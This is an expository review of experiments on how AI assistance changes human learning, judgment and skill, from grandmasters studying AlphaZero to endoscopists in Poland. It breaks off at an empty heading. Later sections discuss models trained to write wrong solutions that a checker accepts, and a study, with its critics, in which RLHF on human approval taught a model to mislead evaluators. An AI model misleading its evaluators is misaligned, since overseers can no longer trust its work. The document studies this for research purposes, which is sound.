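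In *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) added heat maps that highlighted the part of each picture that mattered for categorizing it. About 40 crowdworkers per method studied 20 pictures, then sorted 20 more into three categories without feedback. Random guessing would get about 33% right.

| Lesson | Retinal scans | Chinese characters |
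|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 51% | 47% |
| Random examples with heat maps | 63% | 59% |
| Chosen examples | 65% | 52% |
| Chosen examples with heat maps | 72% | 46% |

The full method was the best for retinal scans and the worst for Chinese characters. For both, the team had derived people's likely mistakes from an image-recognition network. With the characters, the program chose an unusually hard fourth example, which may have misled everyone, since they all got the same sequence. When the team used data from crowdworkers instead, the full method's score rose to 65%. A teaching program with a poor model of its students can teach worse than random examples do. A model of evaluators' mistakes would also need updating as the AI they supervise changes.

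### Choosing the kind of help

A developer who can't choose the cases can still choose how much the AI reveals about each one. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) trained an algorithm to make that choice. Participants read about a fictitious person and picked the better of two sets of exercises. For each case, they saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, the explanation alone, a button that revealed both, or no help from the AI. A typical explanation was that pilates supports flexibility, and participants had to work out how that related to the person's goals.

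The team varied the help given to 142 people, then used the results to train two policies. The accuracy policy maximised correct answers to the current question, and the learning policy maximised correct answers to later questions without help. Both took account of what the participant had got right so far and whether they enjoyed effortful thinking. The two policies resemble the impatient and patient algorithms in the model of Noti and colleagues, but they were trained on data from real people.

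The accuracy policy worked well in both experiments, which had 316 and 964 participants. In the smaller one, people who enjoy effortful thinking got 75% right with the policy, compared with 59% when they worked alone and 71% for the AI by itself. But the policy's inputs included whether the AI was right on each question, and it often withheld help when the AI was wrong. A real system would have to estimate this, so it would probably do less well.

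Learning was harder to improve. In the smaller experiment, the learning policy led to better performance than the accuracy policy on the later unaided questions, but only among people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking. The larger experiment found no reliable overall difference in learning among six kinds of support, including both policies. Each participant answered only six or nine questions after a session of about 15 minutes, so a modest benefit would have been easy to miss.

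In the larger experiment, among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, those who saw only explanations learned more than those who also saw recommendations, but they followed the AI's mistakes more often (p = 0.04 for both). This may be because, when the AI was wrong, its explanation was true but irrelevant, such as a remark about the intensity of running for someone who wanted flexibility. A participant could learn a fact about running from it and still choose the wrong exercises. If the result holds up, a supervisor could learn more about a subject while becoming easier for the AI to mislead.

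### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

In all these lessons, people had supplied the right answers. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stronger than any person, so nobody could supply the answers for a lesson based on its play. Schut and colleagues searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the plans it chose from inferior ones (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They called each pattern a concept and collected chess positions that illustrated it.

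They then used a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero as a test student. They kept only concepts that this student could learn from the illustrative positions and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The student improved more with these positions than with random positions from AlphaZero's games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, next tried to find AlphaZero's move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions and tried new ones that illustrated the same concepts.

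| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters found 25% of AlphaZero's moves before the lesson and 47% afterwards. In one position, a grandmaster had moved a bishop to a natural square, whereas AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. This grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's four moves for the concept behind that position before the lesson, and two of four afterwards.

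Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 positions per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the counts imply that it is at least 0.3. With that larger error, the gain would still be statistically significant but much less certain.

The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters might just have learned to look for stranger moves, although they think players at this level are less susceptible to that. A group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions would have tested this, as the random positions did for the weaker AlphaZero. They rightly call the result a proof of concept.

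Answers were also marked correct only if they matched AlphaZero's choice. According to *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments after the lesson but played something else. The scores may therefore understate what they learned. However, the test did not measure whether they learned to notice when a strong program goes wrong, which is a different skill from predicting its moves.

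### Programmers learning a new library

Most AI assistants answer whatever people ask rather than choosing lessons, so any teaching is a by-product. To measure how much skill people gain from using an assistant, researchers have to test them without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran such an experiment with 52 software engineers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. The rest had only the instructions and web search. All of them then took a 27-point quiz without AI. They knew a quiz was coming, but their instructions were to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

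The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. Shen and Tamkin report a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15%, not the 17% they state. The gap is large either way, at about 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about diagnosing errors, the skill that someone who supervises AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is tentative, but the recordings suggest a possible reason for the gap. The median engineer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz covered, so engineers working without AI got more practice with what they were tested on.

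Watching the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six styles.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
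| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The engineers chose their own styles, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The groups are also tiny. Even without these problems, the table wouldn't show that AI improved learning. Apart from two people who averaged 86%, the best users scored about the same as engineers who had no AI.

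Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, although the least experienced group had only four people. General coding experience evidently doesn't protect people from learning less about a new tool when they use AI.

In the pilot studies, 25% to 35% of participants on one crowdworking platform used AI when the rules forbade it, so Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. In other studies that only ask participants not to use AI, some scores recorded as unaided may reflect help from AI.

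### Fractions, reading and logic puzzles

Liu and four co-authors ran the larger trials on persistence, with people recruited online. Two trials used fraction problems and one used reading comprehension. Some participants had GPT-5 beside the problems, with the solutions already loaded, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

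| | Fractions, original trial | Fractions, repeat | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after AI help | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after AI help | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The original fraction trial exaggerates the harm. Liu's team excluded anyone who failed to solve at least three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The exclusions, including a few for failed attention checks, removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost most of its weakest members. When Liu's team repeated the trial, they screened everyone with a test before the help began. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (about 0.2 standard deviations), and the difference in how often people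 skipped problems could have been due to chance. In the reading trial, both differences were statistically reliable.

Skipping explains only part of the lower scores. In the original trial, people who had used AI were right on about 71% of the problems they answered, compared with 83% for the others. In the reading trial, the figures were about 83% and 90%. Skipped problems and wrong answers need to be distinguished because someone who gives up on a problem may still have the skill to solve it. Skipping also carried no penalty in these trials, whereas an evaluator who skips difficult cases at work may lose pay or have to explain why.

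In the repeat experiment, Liu's team asked people how they had used the AI. Those who mainly wanted answers later solved 65% of problems alone, those who wanted hints solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used it solved 89%. But people who ignore an AI differ from people who ask it for answers, and the comparison group included both. If 12% of that group would also have ignored the AI and scored 89%, the other 88% must have averaged about 75%, compared with 68% for the people who did use the AI. On that assumption, using the AI lowered scores by about seven points, but this calculation doesn't separate the effect of asking for answers from the effect of asking for hints.

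The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points participants lost for requesting AI help. Its 124 participants arranged six objects to satisfy five rules. During the 20-minute middle phase, one group had no AI, and the other two could request help from one. Each request revealed the correct position of one object and reduced the one-point reward for solving the puzzle by 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

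From the opening phase to the final one, when everybody worked alone, performance rose by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaced practice, but the evidence is weak, since even the largest difference had a one-sided p-value just under 0.10. In the final phase, accuracy was about the same in all three groups, but speed differed more clearly. The cheap-help group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI and 87 for the expensive-help group.

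A supervisor who has become slower but no less accurate would still have to check less or leave cases unfinished if the time for each case is fixed. The study also found that AI users later did worse alone than their performance in the assisted phase suggested, so managers who judge staff by their assisted work may overestimate what they can do without it.

### Help that replaces practice

After the researchers accounted for initial ability, participants who spent a larger share of their time working on a puzzle before asking for help improved more at solving puzzles, but the number of requests for help did not predict improvement. For an average participant, an extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with a difference of about 1.5% in predicted accuracy and 2.5% in predicted solving time. The interval for this association barely excludes zero. Participants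 also chose when to ask for help, so the more determined ones may have both waited longer and learned more.

These results suggest that it matters whether people attempt a problem before they see the answer. In the lessons by Singla and Mac Aodha, workers classified each picture before they saw the right answer, and the grandmasters chose a move before they saw AlphaZero's. Both groups could compare their own mistakes with the corrections. The programmers and fraction-solvers could get the answer before attempting the problem, and many did. Correct answers were available in both kinds of experiment, so access to them can't by itself prevent learning.

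An explanation can also leave work for the person to do. Someone who is told that pilates helps flexibility, but not told to choose it, still has to decide whether flexibility is what matters. This may be why people in the exercise study learned more without recommendations. Similarly, a programmer gets practice at working out what is wrong when an assistant points to the line containing a bug instead of repairing it.

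This account is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate the cause, because the lessons also had simpler tasks, clear categories and feedback on every answer. A direct test would give two groups the same AI answers, showing them to one group before its own attempt and to the other group after, and compare their unaided accuracy. The heart-sound and meal experiments varied this order, but they measured accuracy with the AI and did not test what people had learned.

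The kind of help that best supports learning may also differ from the kind that best helps people complete the task, as the formal model of teaching assistants predicts. In the Trio experiment, the four people who handed all their coding to the AI were the fastest.

### Lost skill and skill never acquired

A negative skilling effect doesn't always mean that someone got worse. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" for an expert who stops practising and gets worse, and "never-skilling" for a novice who never gets good. The difference is invisible in a comparison of final scores, as these invented figures show:

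| | Unaided accuracy at the start | After a year with AI | After a year without AI | Skilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewer | 80% | 70% | 80% | −10 points |
| New reviewer | 50% | 60% | 70% | −10 points |

The new reviewer has improved by ten points, and a manager who looked only at that record would probably be pleased. A refresher course might restore the experienced reviewer's skill, but the new reviewer never acquired that skill. Bainbridge had the same concern about plant operators, who would never acquire their predecessors' manual skills.

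The Trio experiment is a clear case of skill never acquired, because nobody knew the library at the start. The logic-puzzle study is similar, since all three groups improved and those with easy access to help seem to have improved least. The fraction trials are harder to classify. In the repeat, people who had mainly asked for answers scored 11 points lower than on their own initial test, while people without AI stayed level. They had probably missed the warm-up that the others got, or stopped trying as hard, rather than lost the skill, since adults don't forget how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour.

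Liu's team proposes that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. If so, the effect might fade after twenty minutes of unaided work, but it could also build up if people use AI every day. Three test problems are too few to tell. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool. In the repeat, the comparison group lost a sidebar too, but it contained only solutions they had already seen, so they had less reason to be annoyed.

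The programmers, puzzle-solvers and participants in Liu's trials all took their final tests in the same session as the help, so these experiments don't show whether the difference would have lasted until the next day. They were also too short to show whether experienced professionals lose skills they have used for years. Even a large gap would matter little if it disappeared after one more hour of practice, but a small one that grew with each month of assisted work could eventually leave an organisation without anyone able to check its AI.

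Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by bringing both groups back a week later, testing them, and then letting everyone practise without AI. If the AI group caught up quickly, the help would have delayed learning rather than prevented it. A test for supervisors should include new AI mistakes as well as ordinary problems, because the exercise study suggests people can learn a subject without getting better at resisting bad advice about it.

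## Experiments in which people and AI learn from each other

None of the AI assistants in the previous section learned from the people they helped. A system that trains on its evaluators' judgments also learns their mistakes, and people who later work with it may make those mistakes more often. The best-known experiments each test part of this loop.

### Sad faces

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) first showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second each. Each person judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy in 100 arrays. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" slightly too often, 53.1% of the time. Glickman and Sharot then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new arrays, the network answered "more sad" 65.3% of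 the time.

To find out why the bias grew, they trained the same network on other sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Labels: accuracy | Labels: bias towards "sad" | Network: accuracy | Network: bias towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
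| Random, slightly more "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The network enlarged the bias only when the labels were noisy. Suppose the labels are random but 53% are "sad". A network that answers "sad" at random 53% of the time will match 50.2% of the labels, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53%. Training therefore pushes the network towards always answering "sad". People's answers were only partly random, so the network learned something about faces and answered "sad" when a face gave little information.

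The network was slightly more accurate than the people who had trained it, but its bias was five times theirs. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have seen an improvement. Judging by its figures, the network was right on about 81% of the sad arrays and 51% of the happy ones. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity was higher than theirs (a d′ of about 0.9 against 0.7), but its criterion was much further from neutral.

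Fifty new people then judged 150 arrays alone and showed no overall bias. For the next 300 arrays, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could change their own. They changed their answer on 33% of the arrays where the network disagreed. Their initial answers, before they saw the network's, also shifted from 50.7% "sad" in the first block of 50 arrays to 61.4% in the last. The study used three more groups of 50 to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of believing they came from an AI.

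| Source of the answers shown | What people believed the source was | "Sad" in first block | "Sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | An AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | An AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The human answers, which came from people who had studied the first group's judgments, were only slightly biased (54.8% "sad"). Both the network's stronger bias and the AI label therefore contributed to the shift.

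This was mainly a change in the standard for calling an array "sad", and it might barely affect an accuracy score. If the new participants were as sensitive as the first group, moving from 50% to 61% "sad" would lower their accuracy by only about half a percentage point, because fewer errors on sad arrays would offset most of the extra errors on happy ones. But their error rate on happy arrays would rise from 37% to 49%. A majority vote among such evaluators would not remove the bias, since they all share it, and a developer would train the next network on their biased answers.

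### Whether the bias would keep growing

Glickman and Sharot describe a snowball effect, but they tested only one cycle of the feedback loop between people and AI. They finished training the network before the new participants interacted with it, and they did not train a second network on those participants' answers.

Their figures allow a rough guess at what would have happened. The first group's bias was 3.1 points, and the network multiplied it by five. The new participants took on about 42% of the network's bias, or 6.4 points on average. One pass doubled the bias, and if both ratios held, each further pass would double it again until it neared its limit. But if the labels had been nearly correct, the network would have passed on a bias of 3 points, people would have picked up just over 1 point, and the bias would have died away. The loop amplifies a bias only if the product of the two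 ratios is greater than one.

The second ratio was much lower in another task, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, then saw an algorithm's estimate. Glickman and Sharot had programmed three algorithms by hand: one that was always right, one that was about 25 points too high on average, and one that was noisy. With the biased algorithm, people's own bias rose from 0.6 points to 2.7, so they took on only about 8% of the algorithm's. At that rate, bias would not keep growing around the loop even if a network multiplied human bias by five. In a longer follow-up with 50 people, the average bias was 5.0 points, which puts the loop close to the point where it would.

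The accurate algorithm improved people's judgment, reducing their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The improvement was larger than with the noisy algorithm, so practice alone can't explain it. But because the accurate algorithm was always right, it in effect gave people perfect feedback after every attempt. A learner trained only on its evaluators' answers has no independent source of correct answers, so the result is better evidence that people learn from correct answers than that a learner and its evaluators can improve each other on their own.

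People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Asking evaluators whether an AI has changed their judgment is therefore a poor way to find out.

Other results support the idea that biased AI can make people more biased. In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot showed people images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, and 85% of the images were of White men. Afterwards, people chose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The choices of people who saw abstract patterns instead did not change reliably. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also found, in several samples of adults, that biased AI output amplified people's stereotypes. The AI in that study was simulated, so it did not learn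 from the participants.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the learned bias lasts. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested people again after removing the AI. Students and online participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells, which supposedly showed whether a patient had a disease. A fictitious AI gave correct advice on most samples but was always wrong on those with 40% of cells in one colour and 60% in the other. People working alone rarely got these samples wrong.

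The second and third of their experiments, with about 200 people each, had two phases.

| Errors on the samples that the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, the skilling effect was −13 percentage points on the samples that tested for the AI's characteristic mistake. Errors on the other kinds of sample stayed close to zero in both groups, so a test using only those would have found almost no effect. The average over all the samples with a right answer was about −4 points.

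Vicente and Matute offer two explanations. People may have been slow to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. Results from samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells give some support to the second explanation. These samples have no right answer, and the AI had never advised on them, but people who had used the AI sorted 58% of them in the direction of its error, compared with 43% for people who had not. In Experiment 3 the figures were 74% and 53%. Scores also varied a great deal between people, which suggests that some adopted the AI's rule almost completely while others ignored it.

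The researchers expected practising alone first to protect people, but those who did so made just as many errors when the AI assisted them as those who did not. Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent errors either, since 81% of participants in Experiment 3 noticed them. The paper describes the influence as long-term, but the evidence doesn't show that, because the unaided phase directly followed the aided one.

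Warning people about AI errors helps somewhat. In three further experiments, Vicente and Matute (2026, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*) found that people adopted less of the AI's bias when told it was wrong 20% of the time than when told it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about AI errors also helped. But people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who never had the AI.

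### Retraining on assisted decisions

Developers often train the next version of an AI on decisions that people made with the current one. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, model what happens over many such versions. Let u be the AI's score and D(u) the average score of people who use it. If the next AI copies those people's decisions perfectly, its score is

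uₜ₊₁ = D(uₜ).

Each version of the AI is better than the last when people improve on its suggestions, so that D(u) is greater than u, and worse when they make the suggestions worse. The process settles where D(u) = u, at either a high or a low score. At that point the AI and its users perform equally well, and under perfect copying they also agree, so a company that judges its AI by how well it matches human decisions can't tell whether the score is high or low.

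To estimate D, Sühr and colleagues had 1,408 people choose which of 18 items to pack into a knapsack to get the most value within a weight limit. Scores are percentages of the best possible value, which a computer can calculate exactly. People with the worst AI, which scored 72% by itself, scored 89.4%. With the best AI, which scored 92.0%, they scored 92.6%, an improvement over the AI that could have been due to chance. The curve therefore implies that retraining would bring even the worst AI up to about 92%, only slightly above the 90.9% that people scored working alone.

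Sühr and colleagues trained all six AIs on optimal solutions and never retrained them on the participants' answers. They acknowledge that they inferred the later rounds from the curve. The assumption of perfect copying is also doubtful, since the network in the faces experiment was more accurate than its human teachers and much more biased. Each participant solved only ten problems, so D describes newcomers. If people check less carefully after months with an AI, the curve will fall, and the stable point may fall too.

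### Work that is easier to check

Evaluators can also become more accurate because the learner's work has changed. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write solutions that a weaker checker could verify. They built on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021, in which a "prover" produces an argument and a "verifier" decides whether to accept it.

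The prover solved grade-school maths problems with known answers. The verifier was a much smaller model, in the main example with a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Each round had two stages:

1. The verifier trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
2. The prover trained in two roles. In the "helpful" role it gained reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones.

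The aim is to train a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects incorrect ones, even when a prover has been trained to get them accepted (soundness).

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, the model became very accurate, but people found its solutions harder to judge. As the rounds of the game went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and much more often correct, although it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax.

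The evaluators' accuracy rose because the solutions became more readable, not because the evaluators became more skilled. Seventy-five contractors judged randomly assigned solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds for each, and never learned whether their judgments were right. The researchers limited everyone to four hours "to prevent learning and fatigue effects". There is no reason to think the contractors would have judged the less readable solutions any better than before if they had gone back to them.

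An earlier pilot shows why this precaution mattered. Over a month, ten people judged the sneaky prover's solutions in the order of the training rounds, and their accuracy fell. The prover's mistakes may have become subtler, but the evaluators may also have become tired or careless, so Kirchner and colleagues mark the pilot as potentially flawed.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, later tried to remove the legibility tax by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model, a "translator", to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. Over two rounds, accuracy stayed at 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the ordinary game. They ran no tests with people, so their claim that the output became more legible is supported only by their own reading of it.

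Newer models still have this problem. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the reasoning of the more accurate and efficient ones tended to be less useful to weaker models. Once the researchers accounted for accuracy, reward models' scores were almost unrelated to this usefulness, so ordinary training is unlikely to correct the problem. Legibility to a weak model may still differ from legibility to a person. The theory has a similar gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the classical mathematics of interactive proofs treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, which no human evaluator does.

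Training can also make a model's work harder to check, particularly when the reward depends on human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on approval raised evaluators' error rates without clearly improving the model's work.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, raises a serious objection to that finding. It reports that the code for the reading-comprehension task cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the stories at all. Under those conditions, the model could hardly have learned to answer correctly. When the critics supplied the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Wen's team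 replied that limited information is a realistic feature of human evaluation.

The critics are more convincing about the one set-up they reran, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it cannot answer. But they did not repeat the tests with people or run a corrected version of the programming task, where the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. They also accept that rewarding approval can create an incentive to mislead. The size of the effect in ordinary training is therefore uncertain.

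### What a full test would need

In most of these studies, at least one side of the loop stayed still.

| Study | What the AI learned from | Rounds | Did people change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | One group's answers | One | Yes, but in a different group |
| Vicente and Matute | Nothing, as its advice was fixed | None | Yes |
| Sühr and colleagues | Optimal solutions | None, only extrapolated | Not tested over time |
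| Kirchner and colleagues | Known answers and a smaller AI | Several, between AIs | Design aimed to prevent it |
| Kim and Lee | Known answers and a smaller AI | Two, between AIs | No human participants |
| Wen and colleagues | Automatic stand-ins for human ratings | One | Not tested over time |

Moghaddam and Alipour found the same gap in the wider literature, where almost no work measures whether adaptation on both sides improves joint results over time. They also warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can wear away the knowledge that people have and the AI lacks. Such measurements should cover this risk, because that knowledge is the reason for having a human evaluator.

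A full test would keep the same evaluators for several rounds and assign them at random to four conditions. In the first, the AI would retrain after each round on its own evaluators' judgments. In the second it would retrain on correct answers, in the third it would never retrain, and in the fourth people would work without AI. Comparing the first two conditions would show how evaluators are affected when the AI learns from their mistakes. The fourth would show the effect of practice, which nobody could isolate for the DeepMind raters who improved between waves. As in any trial of a program that learns from its users, each condition that uses AI would need many small groups, each with its own copy.

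After every round, all participants would judge items with known answers on their own. Some items should be of the same kinds in every round, to measure skill on a fixed set of problems. Others should contain the current AI's typical mistakes, because Vicente and Matute found nearly all of the damage on such items. The researchers would score sound and flawed items separately, to detect changes in people's standards like the one in the faces experiment. Distinguishing a bias that keeps growing from one that levels off probably takes at least three rounds, and a final test some weeks later would show whether the bias lasts.

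An experiment of this kind would be technically easy for a task like judging faces, where the correct answers are known and a small network can learn from a few thousand labels. It would be far more expensive for code review or medical diagnosis, where correct answers cost more to establish and an evaluator's skill may take months to change.

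## Records from clinics, games and offices

Hospitals, Go tournaments and software companies keep records over months or years, long enough for people's skills to change. These records also cover work with real patients, opponents and customers, which most experiments lack. But in most of these records, neither who started using AI nor when they started was random, so other changes over the same period can look like changes in skill.

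### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skills comes from colonoscopies at four clinics in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen.

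The four clinics installed such software in late 2021 for a trial that switched it on automatically on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the software arrived, to give the doctors time to adjust.

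Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. It estimates the skilling effect only if the rate would have stayed at 28.4% without the AI, and the study had no comparison clinics without AI to check this.

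The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and they found eight cancers, compared with six earlier. If they were missing more growths, the additional ones were mostly smaller.

### Patients, workload and assignment

The most obvious rival explanation is that the patients changed. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to patients who had other reasons for an examination, many of them from waiting lists. The number of these diagnostic examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Some of the new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the clinics had no recorded reason for referral for more than a third of the patients in the analysis.

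The mix of patients would have to change a lot to explain the whole fall. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of the patients aged 60 or over and 15% of the younger ones. If some unrecorded difference between patients mattered as much as age, the high-risk share would have to drop by 29 percentage points to lower the detection rate by six points. But a smaller shift could easily explain part of the fall, and the confidence interval includes a true fall of less than two points.

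The number of adenomas per patient is weak evidence in the same direction. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.91 before and 1.92 after. This average should fall if doctors search less thoroughly, but it need not fall if the clinic sees fewer patients with adenomas. The estimate is too imprecise, however, to rule out a fall of about a third of an adenoma per patient.

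If the doctors were busier, they might also have hurried. The study has no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because withdrawal time can strongly affect detection. It is unclear whether the doctors were busier overall, since the extra diagnostic examinations replaced screening ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists the season and longer-term trends as other possible causes.

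The trial's random assignment doesn't remove these problems. It determined which later days had AI, so it supports a comparison of later days with and without AI. The main result instead compares an earlier period with a later one. Zhou adds that the paper doesn't make clear whether every later patient without AI had been randomised.

After the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations on days with AI, which was more than on days without it but less than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because AI had already worsened the doctors' unaided work, which the trials used for comparison. The figures fit that idea, but they would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

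The results also differed between clinics. These rates come from the paper's counts:

| Clinic | Before AI | After, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Rates fell furthest at the two clinics where they had been highest. UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* takes this as a sign that top performers are at the greatest risk of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues more cautiously point out that the pattern could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high rate falls back because luck had helped to raise it. Regression can explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but it can't easily explain why the average fell, unless the clinics happened to start using AI after an unusually good few months.

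### What the doctors may have lost

Even if AI caused the fall in detection, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still using the software on other days and may have got used to waiting for it to mark something. If so, their detection rate could recover within days of the clinic removing it.

In a letter to the journal about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the image when they had AI, and infer that endoscopists look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps. That mechanism is plausible, but the experiment measured eye movements while the AI was on, and the Polish result concerns days when it was off.

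van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in another letter under the study's own title, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor whose software reliably spots polyps might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues think this is safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The Polish data give no direct support to the idea that doctors got better at something else, because the study didn't measure those other skills.

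In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call the work hypothesis-generating and ask for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also say the fall came once AI "was withdrawn", which is a little misleading because the clinics were still using it.

### Later colonoscopy studies

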